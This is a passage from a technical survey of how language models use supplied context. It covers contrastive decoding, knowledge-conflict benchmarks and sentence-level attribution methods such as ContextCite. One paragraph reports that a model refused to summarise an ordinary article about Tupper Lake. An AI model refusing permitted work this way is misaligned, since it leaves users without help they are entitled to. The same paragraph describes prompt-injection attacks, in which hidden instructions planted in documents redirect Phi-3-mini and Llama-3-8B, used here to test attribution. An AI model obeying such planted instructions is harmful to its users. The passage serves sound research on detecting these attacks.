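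With α = 1, each token's score is the square of its probability with the passage, divided by its probability without the passage. For Argentina, "Three" scores 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20, "Two" scores 0.55² / 0.85 = 0.36, and everything else together scores 0.03. Dividing by the total of about 3.58 gives "Three" a probability of 0.89. The passage makes "Three" eight times more probable, and the method amplifies that change.

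For Uruguay, "Two" scores 0.90² / 0.88 = 0.92 and "Three" scores 0.06² / 0.01 = 0.36. The passage raises the probability of "Two" only from 0.88 to 0.90, because the model could already answer correctly without it. The passage raises "Three" sixfold, from 0.01 to 0.06, perhaps because the number appears there for some other reason. With context-aware decoding, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.71. A system that always picks the most probable token would still answer "Two", but one that samples at random would be wrong 29% of the time instead of 10%. At α = 2, "Three" would overtake "Two".

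In 2023, Shi and colleagues used context-aware decoding to raise LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%, counting only exact matches with the substitute answer. The model is now obsolete, and it did poorly even with unaltered passages, where its score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. Part of the gain probably came from getting a model without instruction tuning to answer from the passage at all. The 11-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 gained only 4.1 points on NQ-Swap, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and lost three points on unaltered passages. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on Natural Questions. This could happen because a model that can already answer without the passage has little to gain from the contrast, as in the Uruguay example.

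The method also changed summaries, such as one of an article about the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally. The summary from ordinary decoding called him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, although neither detail is in the passage shown in the paper. With context-aware decoding, the summary mentioned only his death and best-known roles, all of which were in the article.

### Measuring dependence and forcing it

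The opening section used the log-probability difference to measure how much a finished text depended on its context. Context-aware decoding uses the same difference to choose the text, favouring tokens for which it is large, so its output will tend to score high on this measure. A high score is therefore not evidence of how the model uses passages under ordinary decoding.

NQ-Swap measures dependence through behaviour, so a low memorisation ratio can mean either that a model follows passages over its memory or that it had no memory of the answer. Longpre and colleagues' filter doesn't fully separate these cases, because a model can answer correctly from the original passage without having memorised the answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compares the ratio with a susceptibility score, which measures how easily contexts sway a model's answers. The score can distinguish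 among questions with ratios near zero, including some that the model may never have been able to answer from memory.

Training can also make a model rely on the passage it is given. Longpre and colleagues trained their model on both original and altered passages. This nearly eliminated memorised answers and raised the model's F1 score on questions from a different collection by 4 to 7 points. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) give a model a list of claims and ask for a text that contains those claims and no others. In some of their test biographies, they swap one famous person for another, so that Oscar Wilde becomes a pioneer of quantum mechanics.

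To train the model, the researchers remove some claims from a list and generate a second text from what remains. Each training example contains one of the two lists. The original text is the better answer for the full list and the second text is the better answer for the shortened one, so whether a text is good depends on the input. This training, after an initial round on ordinary examples, raised the average F1 score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 69.1% to 91.0%. The score penalises both added and missing claims.

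### Separating the passage from the instruction

Asking the question alone removes both the passage and the instruction to use it. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, November 2026) therefore divides a prompt into four parts: a directive ("Answer the question using the passage"), a sentence about the format of the answer, the passage and the question. The paper creates two altered prompts, called matched views, that each change only one part. One replaces the directive with an instruction to ignore the passage and use the model's own knowledge, and the other replaces the passage with one that belongs to another question.

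The researchers first used these views to measure how much the answers depended on the passage and on the directive. Six models answered 200 questions, once with the NQ-Swap passage and once with the original. Replacing the passage lowered the log-probability of the answers by several nats, while replacing the directive lowered it by a fraction of a nat. The median ratio between the two drops was 22 to 1. The passage also affected the choice between the substitute and the memorised answer about seven times as much as the directive did.

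The directive mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory. Its median effect fell from 0.37 nats with altered passages to 0.15 with the originals, a drop of 59%, while the passage's effect dropped by 31%. This makes sense because "use the passage" and "use your own knowledge" lead to the same answer when the two sources agree. Lee and colleagues concluded that they could amplify the directive strongly without much risk to ordinary answers.

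Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, gives each view its own strength:

score = ℓ + γ_D (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E (ℓ − ℓ_E)

Here ℓ is a token's log-probability with the full prompt, ℓ_D is its log-probability with the opposite directive, and ℓ_E is its log-probability with the unrelated passage. The researchers set the strength to 1.0 for the directive and 0.5 for the passage.

They tested the method on two sets of passages that contradict memory, NQ-Swap and FaithEval. FaithEval is a multiple-choice benchmark in which the passage supports an option that is false in reality. They also tested it on three sets of ordinary passages. The table gives average scores for the six models, which have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, with the change from ordinary sampling in brackets. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

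| Method | What it contrasts with the full prompt | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Nothing | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | The question alone | 68.1 (+7.8) | 72.6 (−2.1) |
| AdaCAD | The question alone, more strongly where the two runs disagree | 63.4 (+3.2) | 74.8 (+0.1) |
| Random-passage decoding | An unrelated passage | 66.1 (+5.8) | 74.4 (−0.3) |
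| Instructive Decoding | The opposite directive | 66.0 (+5.8) | 74.7 (0.0) |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | Both, separately | 67.4 (+7.2) | 75.5 (+0.8) |

On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding made 7.1% of sampling's correct answers wrong, compared with 3.7% for the new method. One question asks who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage lists "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama-3.1-8B normally answers "Rashida Jones", but with context-aware decoding it answered "Zooey Rice". The model could already name the actress without the passage, so the contrast favoured the other name in the passage, as it did "Three" in the Uruguay example.

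The older method remains slightly better on altered passages, but its overall average would be higher only if more than about four-fifths of a system's passages contradicted the model's memory, which is unlikely outside a benchmark. The new method takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling, and Lee and colleagues tested it only on short or multiple-choice answers. A stricter instruction to follow the passage, even when it contradicts the model's knowledge, adds almost no time and raised the NQ-Swap score by 3.4 points. Factorized decoding added another 6.5.

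### When the passage is wrong

All these tests count the passage's answer as correct even when it is false, such as the claim that the United States fought Taiwan in 1917. Someone whose search engine retrieves a false page needs a model that rejects the page's false claims. Lee and colleagues advise checking passages from uncontrolled sources before using their method.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, built a benchmark called TriState-Bench to test both directions. They first ask a model three versions of each question without a passage, and keep the facts it always gets right or always gets wrong. They then test three situations:

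- correction, where the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right
- resistance, where the memory is right and the passage is wrong
- agreement, where both are right

Their decoding rule comes from a general formula in which a token's new probability is proportional to

p(y | x)^(1 − τ) × p(y | c, x)^τ

With τ = 1, the model decodes as usual. Context-aware decoding sets τ to 1 + α, so it always goes beyond what the passage alone would suggest. A value between 0 and 1 moves the model back towards its memory. Jiang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Regime Routing, chooses τ separately for each token. If the most probable token has a higher probability with the passage than without it, τ rises above 1, and otherwise it falls below 1. How far τ moves from 1 depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

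The table gives the percentage of exact matches with the true answer for two of the four models. Neither had instruction tuning.

| Model | Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary decoding | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Context-aware decoding | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama3-8B | Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary decoding | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
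| Qwen2.5-7B | Context-aware decoding | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive Regime Routing | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

Even without the contrast used in context-aware decoding, the models nearly always followed a false passage. All four answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without a passage, but answered "Lyon" when the passage named Lyon as the capital.

Context-aware decoding also did badly on correction, the case it was designed for. Much of this failure came from answers that were too short or too long, which exact matching counts as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop early, writing "Greenland" for "Greenland shark", while Llama3-8B often continued past the right answer and copied from the passage. Lee and colleagues got much better results with context-aware decoding, possibly because they used instruction-tuned models and, on most of their tests, gave partial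 credit for overlapping words.

Adaptive Regime Routing still failed in at least two-thirds of the resistance cases, scoring between 15.8% and 33.3% across the four models. Three of the four models lost two to four points on correction, although Jiang and colleagues write that the method doesn't sacrifice it. On ordinary Natural Questions passages, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

The rule treats confidence as a sign of reliability, which it often isn't. In the Argentina example, the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.85 without the passage but only 0.55 with it. The rule would therefore favor the outdated memory and lower "Three" from 0.40 to about 0.32. Conversely, a false passage that makes the model more confident would push τ above 1.

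Whether to trust the passage or the model's memory depends on where the passage comes from, and next-token probabilities don't contain that information. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports gains of 76 to 96 points for a Qwen model when memory can correct wrong facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. However, the paper advises against such corrections when the context is newer and more authoritative than the model. Memory is still useful in that case if the answer labels which statements come from it.

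### Doubts from image models

Context-aware decoding is a form of contrastive decoding. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives the general formula as softmax[z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)], where z⁺ are the logits from a preferred run and z⁻ those from a worse one. In visual contrastive decoding, the worse run uses the same image with noise added. Subtracting its logits should make the model less likely to mention objects that are probable given its training but absent from the image.

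Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the benchmark gains have other causes. Their main test, POPE, consists of questions about whether an object is in a picture, and the correct answer is "Yes" half of the time. On one set of questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes" too rarely, 39.2% of the time. Visual contrastive decoding raised this share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time, the method raised the share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

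The researchers then tried sham methods that couldn't improve the model's visual perception. One changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities. It scored 89.6% on the first set, higher than the real method.

A second cause is a filter that these methods apply before sampling. It removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, usually one-tenth. In one example, the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. The filter removes "Yes", so the model always answers "No", and the contrast contributes nothing to this improvement. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token, would give the same answer.

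Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that the contrast pushed 96.5% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's false "Yes" answers further towards "Yes". The contrast was about the same size for false and correct "Yes" answers. One reason is that the model could still partly tell from the noisy image whether the object was there, so the subtraction cancelled much of the useful information.

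They also tested written descriptions of images. With ordinary sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding. Replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size lowered the rate to 51.4%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 50.0%. Greedy decoding also had the lowest rates for the two newer models they tested. The analysis of "Yes" answers covered only LLaVA.

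Neither study tested text passages, and the greedy decoding explanation doesn't fit them well. Shi and colleagues already used greedy decoding as the baseline in their conflict experiments, and Lee and colleagues found that less random sampling improved scores on altered passages by only about 0.2 points. Removing a passage also removes the substitute answer completely, whereas noise leaves part of the image visible.

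The objection about a push in one direction applies more closely here. Every passage in NQ-Swap contradicts the original answer, and the benchmark always counts the substitute as correct. A method that pushes every answer towards the passage will therefore score well, just as a push towards "Yes" helps on questions where the model says "No" too often. The same push causes the losses on ordinary passages and the failures to resist false ones.

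### How recent models handle a contradiction

Contrastive methods need the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, which commercial services often withhold, so users of those models have to rely on instructions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. He put one false sentence before each question, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis. In a second test, the model answered without the false sentence, then saw it presented as a new, conflicting source. In a third, on 100 questions, he warned the model in the prompt that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge.

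The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence shown first | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

By default, these models follow the context far more than the T5 models of 2021 did. When told to change this behavior, the three closed models did so almost completely and the two open ones only partly. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time.

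The rates in the first column are high partly because the models often had no correct memory to override. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly and Claude 52.0%. Models were more likely to keep their answers about well-known subjects. After committing to an answer, Claude abandoned it for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the most popular ones.

The kind of false text also matters. Jeripity Venkata suggests that models resist passages like those in NQ-Swap because the rest of the text still fits the original answer. A passage about a declaration of war in April 1917 still points to Germany after "Taiwan" replaces Germany's name. If so, some answers counted as memorised may come from careful reading. His experiment doesn't test this, since it uses only single sentences.

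Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used whole passages and found a frontier model, GPT-5.2, much easier to mislead. They told it to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. It scored 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible, such as a claim that a witch's dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable responses to the passage.

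When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. Asking models for explanations or repeating the passage made them rely more on the passage, which helped when the answer was supposed to come from it but hurt otherwise.

An instruction can also leave the choice to the model, as in a *FutureBench* (2026) prompt that asks it to judge whether the context is relevant and credible, and then to use it, rely on its own knowledge or reply "NOT_SUPPORTED". That judgment may be hardest for facts that change. Augenstein reports that a fact's tendency to change was the most consistent predictor that a context would fail to persuade a model, ahead of the fact's popularity. These are also the facts for which a recent document is most likely to be right and the model's memory out of date.

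## ContextCite: scoring which sentences an answer depends on

Removing or replacing a whole passage shows whether an answer depends on it, but not which part of it matters. A retrieved document can run to hundreds of sentences, and someone checking an answer needs to know which ones to read. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random sets of sentences and uses the results to estimate how much each sentence contributed to the answer. It needs the model's probabilities but doesn't need its internal values, unlike ALTI+, the attribution method for translation systems.

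### How ContextCite works

The method starts from an answer that the model has already written and keeps that answer fixed. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a shortened context by keeping or deleting each sentence at random, with equal probability.
3. Give the model the shortened context and the question, and record the probability it assigns to the original answer.
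4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually between 32 and 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded values from which sentences were present. Its weights are the attribution scores.

To score one statement in a longer answer, the user records the probability of that statement alone, given the context, the question and the part of the answer before it.

The linear model predicts the logit of the probability, not the probability itself:

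logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

(In the previous section, "logit" meant a raw score for a single token. Here it is a rescaled probability.) A sum of weights can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The logit has no such limits, so it is easier to predict with a sum:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and w₁ is that sentence's score. The constant b is the prediction for an empty context.

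When there are more sentences than trials, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a type of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. This makes sense only if most sentences don't matter. To check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, and found that only a few deletions changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In theory, the number of trials must grow in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

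In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. With only 32 trials, ContextCite found weights that closely predicted the effect of further deletions. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability. Deleting both lowered the logit by about the sum of the drops from deleting each one alone, as a linear model predicts.

### Contribution and support

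Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution. Contributive attribution, which ContextCite performs, identifies the sources that cause a model to produce a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support or imply the statement, and is the usual standard for citations that a model writes itself.

Corroborative and contributive methods can give different results for the clinic note from the opening section. If a model misreads "15 mg" as "50 mg", no sentence in the note supports its summary, so a corroborative method finds nothing. A contributive method should identify the sentence with the misread dose. If the model took "50 mg" from memory, no sentence should score high. High scores can therefore help a reader recognise a grounded error.

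The two kinds can also be combined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the highest-scoring sentences for each of its own answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. On two question sets, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than giving the model the whole context.

### Testing the scores

If a sentence really contributed to an answer, deleting it should make the answer less probable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures based on this idea. The top-k log-probability drop deletes the k sentences with the highest scores:

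top-k drop = log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the top k sentences)

The linear datamodeling score tests all the sentence scores together. In each trial, the researchers delete a random set of sentences and add up the scores of those that remain. They then rank the trials by this sum and by the answer's actual probability, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings, which has a maximum of 1.

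They compared ContextCite with four simpler methods:

- leave-one-out, which deletes each sentence in turn and records the drop in log-probability
- attention, which adds up the weight the model's attention gives to the words of a sentence
- gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer's log-probability is to small changes in the vectors for those words
- similarity in meaning between the sentence and the statement

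The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN/DailyMail (news summaries). With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods for both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Attention nearly matched ContextCite for Llama but did badly for Phi. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out calculates that drop for every sentence. However, it needs one run of the model per sentence, and the TyDi QA articles have 166 sentences on average.

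*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) repeated the comparison with three newer methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and continues with the highest-scoring parts. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores individual tokens. The table gives linear datamodeling scores for Llama-3-8B.

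| Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Trinh and colleagues point out that part of ContextCite's advantage on this measure comes from fitting its weights to the same kind of random deletions that the measure uses.

Prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction to the model in a document, allows a more independent test because the researchers know which sentence changed the answer. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks on the same model, and 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. One of the misses may not be an error, because Phi-3-mini refused to summarise the article, which was about Tupper Lake in New York, even without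 the hidden instruction. ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire.

### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose the clinic note states the 15 mg dose in two sentences, one in the nurse's entry and one in a list of medicines. The answer "15 mg" has a probability of 0.90 if at least one of these sentences is present and 0.05 if neither is (both numbers are invented).

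| Sentences present | Probability of "15 mg" | Logit | Probability predicted by the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.97 |
| Nurse's entry only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.71 |
| Medicine list only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.16 |

Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, because deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.90. A linear fit without the LASSO penalty does better, because it also uses the trials in which both sentences are missing. The average logit is 2.20 when the nurse's entry is present and (2.20 − 2.94) / 2 = −0.37 when it is absent. The difference, 2.57, is the score of each sentence, though LASSO would lower it slightly.

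The linear model still gets the probabilities wrong, as the last column shows, because it can't represent "either one is enough". Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to have trouble when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest checking the linear model's predictions on a few held-back trials before trusting its scores.

The problem grows quickly with repetition. If the note states the dose five times, only one trial in 32 omits every copy, and the unpenalised score of each copy falls to 0.32. With ten copies, there is a 97% chance that none of 32 trials omits them all. Every copy would then score about zero, although the answer depends entirely on the note.

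The Shapley value, a different way of dividing credit, comes from game theory. A sentence's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that sentence is added, with sentences added one at a time in every possible order. Identical sentences always get equal shares of the total effect. In the example, each of two copies gets 2.57, as before, but each of ten still gets 0.51. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three AI agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out scores each agent at zero, whereas equal shares would be about 4.67 points each. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a method for deciding which passages to keep in a prompt, also documents a failure of leave-one-out caused by redundancy.

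Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every possible subset of sentences, so researchers estimate them. Kernel SHAP does this with a linear regression like ContextCite's, but gives some trials more weight than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two and found that ContextCite's equal weighting identified sentences with more influence on the answer, especially with few trials. They measured influence by the top-k drop, which doesn't test whether a method shares credit fairly among copies of the same sentence.

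Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues take the opposite view in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), that repetition should earn no credit. Their score, RISE, measures how much information part of the context provides about the output that the rest does not. In their example, a traveller asks three people the way to a café. The first says to turn left, the second repeats this, and the third says to turn right. Sengupta and colleagues want most of the credit for the left turn to go to the first person. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero, so if the first two give identical advice, neither gets any credit.

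The experiments offer little evidence that RISE improves on leave-one-out. In a test on the small model GPT-2 with overlapping passages, the two methods had identical results on both measures. A separate test measured how much duplication distorts the scores. RISE scored 0.50, which was better than a deletion-based method (0.73) but worse than attention (0.29).

The right approach depends on what the score is for. A score of zero from leave-one-out or RISE means that the user can delete that sentence and keep the answer. Deleting every sentence with a score of zero may not be safe, however, and in the clinic note it would remove the dose altogether. Shapley values would show that both sentences carry the dose, but not that the user can delete one of them and keep the answer.

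### When the model already knows the content

A sentence can also score low because the model doesn't need it. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B correctly answers that the politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia. The highest score for any sentence in the article is 0.04, compared with 34.3 for the highest-scoring source sentence in a news summary example. The model may have learned Askin's party in training. But an article about a Liberal politician probably mentions the party many times, so the low scores could also come from redundancy.

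Trinh and colleagues studied this ambiguity. They distinguish a text's contribution from that of the knowledge in it. Their example is a passage stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. The passage supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the passage changes little. An automatic system might then discard the passage, even though a user needs it to check the answer.

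To control what a model knows, they compared each model before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant passages. Three passages come from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of fine-tuning. GPT-4o smoothed the six into one continuous text, with labels recording each part's source. The fine-tuning clearly added knowledge, since accuracy without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

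The study uses four measures:

- The base-model score tests whether the top-ranked passages matter to the model before fine-tuning. It combines how much of the accuracy gained from the full context these passages provide on their own with how much of that gain disappears when they are removed.
- Ranking consistency measures how well a method's ranking of the passages before fine-tuning agrees with its ranking afterwards. It gives the most weight to the top of the list, and 1 means full agreement.
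- The preservation score is an average of these two that is high only if both are high.
- Source separation is the share of passages that a method correctly traces to the fine-tuning documents or to the new ones. Guessing scores 0.5.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in that order. The base-model scores are for the top three passages.

| Method | Ranking consistency | Base-model score |
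|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42, 0.39, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.49, 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43, 0.42, 0.46 | 0.13, 0.53, 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36, 0.34, 0.47 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36, 0.34, 0.37 | 0.53, 0.65, 0.66 |

TracLLM was usually the best at finding passages that mattered to the original model, but its rankings were among the least stable. For Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone provided the whole gain from the context, yet removing them lost only 44% of that gain. The other three passages evidently contained much of the same information. No method's preservation score exceeded 0.48.

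After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, as expected if the models needed the passages less. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. This method compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context, and does not measure how deletions affect the answer's probability.

None of the four methods could separate the two sources. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. The methods produce scores, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert them into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage counted as new information if its share of the total score was at least what an equal split would give it, and otherwise as information the model already had. On the two smaller models, the results stayed near chance at every possible threshold, so the choice of threshold does not explain the failure.

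However, the test may be nearly impossible for any method based on deletion. It includes only questions that the original model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context. The fine-tuned model needs none of the six passages to answer them, so deleting a new passage may change its answer as little as deleting a familiar one.

Low ranking consistency can also be interpreted in different ways. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage supporting the answer still contributes after the model has learned its content, so its rank shouldn't change. For Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a score describes what a particular model relied on, which changes when the model learns the content. Fine-tuning on unrelated documents might also reorder the passages, but the study doesn't test this. The base-model scores for Llama-3-8B with ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also seem to be based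 on few questions, because the underlying figures are all multiples of one-eighth, allowing for rounding.

The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning is only a stand-in for what models learn in their original training, but their central point doesn't depend on these details. A low score can mean either that a sentence is irrelevant or that the model already knows its content. The usual measures can't reveal this problem because they also work by deleting text.

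Running the model once more with no context narrows down the explanations for low leave-one-out scores. In the invented clinic example, removing the whole note lowers the probability of "15 mg" from 0.90 to 0.05, so the low scores for both sentences must come from redundancy. If the probability fell only to 0.88, the model could have produced the dose from memory or guessed it from the question. But then an irrelevant sentence and a sentence stating the dose would both score about zero, and a reader would have to compare them with the answer to tell which was which.

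### Answers that rest on earlier answers

A part of the context can also get a low score when the answer depends on it indirectly. Suppose the context gives a person's year of birth, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that ContextCite may not attribute the second sentence to anything in the context, because the model calculates the age from its own previous sentence, which stays in place when ContextCite deletes parts of the context.

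Long conversations with AI agents contain many such steps. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim depends on an earlier message in which the agent combined the customer's health problem with a record of the insurance. But ordinary attribution gives the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation and contains nothing about insurance.

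Tokengeist applies an attribution method repeatedly, first to find the messages that contributed most to a statement, then to find what contributed to those messages, until it reaches something the user or the system's instructions provided. On transcripts from TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average with the two strongest attention-based methods. Language models produced the reference answers, with some human checking, so the figures measure agreement with a plausible account of where each claim came from rather than with what caused the agent to write it.

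### The number of model calls

ContextCite with 32 trials takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer, although the trials can run in parallel and be reused for other statements in the same answer. Leave-one-out is slower for long contexts because scoring every token in a 100,000-token prompt would take 100,000 runs.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved in November that the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the prompt. For a permitted error ε, their algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values with a number of runs proportional to

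√log(1/ε) / ε

or one run per token if that is fewer. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm represents the deletion of each token as a number from 0 (the token is present) to 1 (the token is gone). A single backward pass through the model gives the effect of slightly increasing each token's number. To estimate the effect of deleting a token completely, the algorithm also needs the curvature and higher-order terms, which it estimates by changing all the tokens' numbers together in random combinations. It calculates the effect exactly for the tokens whose estimates are least certain.

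The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, a condition the researchers call stability. They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B on one prompt containing twelve short passages, and found that the first four terms did shrink. They calculated the exact effect of the only passage relevant to the question, and used the new method on the other eleven. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the twelve passages in turn might have been faster.

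The algorithm needs less computation to find leave-one-out values but does not change what they mean, so a fact that appears twice will still score zero. The backward pass also requires access to the model's weights.

### Attribution for closed models

ContextCite doesn't need a model's weights, but it needs the probability the model assigns to a chosen answer, which many commercial services don't provide. One workaround is to use an open model as a stand-in. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether scores from one model apply to another. It compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, but couldn't include the Claude and GPT-5 families because they return no log-probabilities.

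The main test used 3,270 yes/no questions with passages. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that another model's scores explain.

| Pairs of models | Agreement on answers (median r²) | Agreement on sentence scores (median r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.718 | 0.451 |
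| One open and one closed model | 0.669 | 0.404 |

The median r² between pairs of models was 0.451, compared with 0.175 for shuffled scores and at least 0.913 for repeated measurements. The models therefore agree well above noise, but their scores are far from interchangeable. For pairs of one open and one closed model, r² on sentence scores ranged from 0.031 to 0.555. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for all pairs fell to 0.168.

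Agreement on answers was higher partly because two models that both answer "yes" look similar even if their confidence differs. On questions that both models answered correctly, they agreed more on the sentence scores than on confidence.

The models also distributed their attention similarly, with a median r² of 0.904 among the open ones. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's sentence scores (r² = 0.002). Similar attention patterns therefore don't show that two models depend on the same evidence.

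Using an open model as a stand-in for a closed one works best when one sentence clearly settles the question. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of questions where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. In the rest, it was right 47% of the time. An auditor can use the open model's scores to tell which group a question falls into, but Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help.

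*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the text of prompts and responses. It trains a small model to tell a closed model's real responses from mismatched ones, then uses that model to train a second one, which picks out the prompt sentences most compatible with a given sentence in the response. Once trained, the second model requires no further calls to the closed model.

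Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, not causal. If a prompt states a fact and the response repeats it, the two sentences match whether the closed model's answer came from the prompt or from its training. This method is therefore closer to a test of support than to ContextCite, which measures the effect of removing a sentence.

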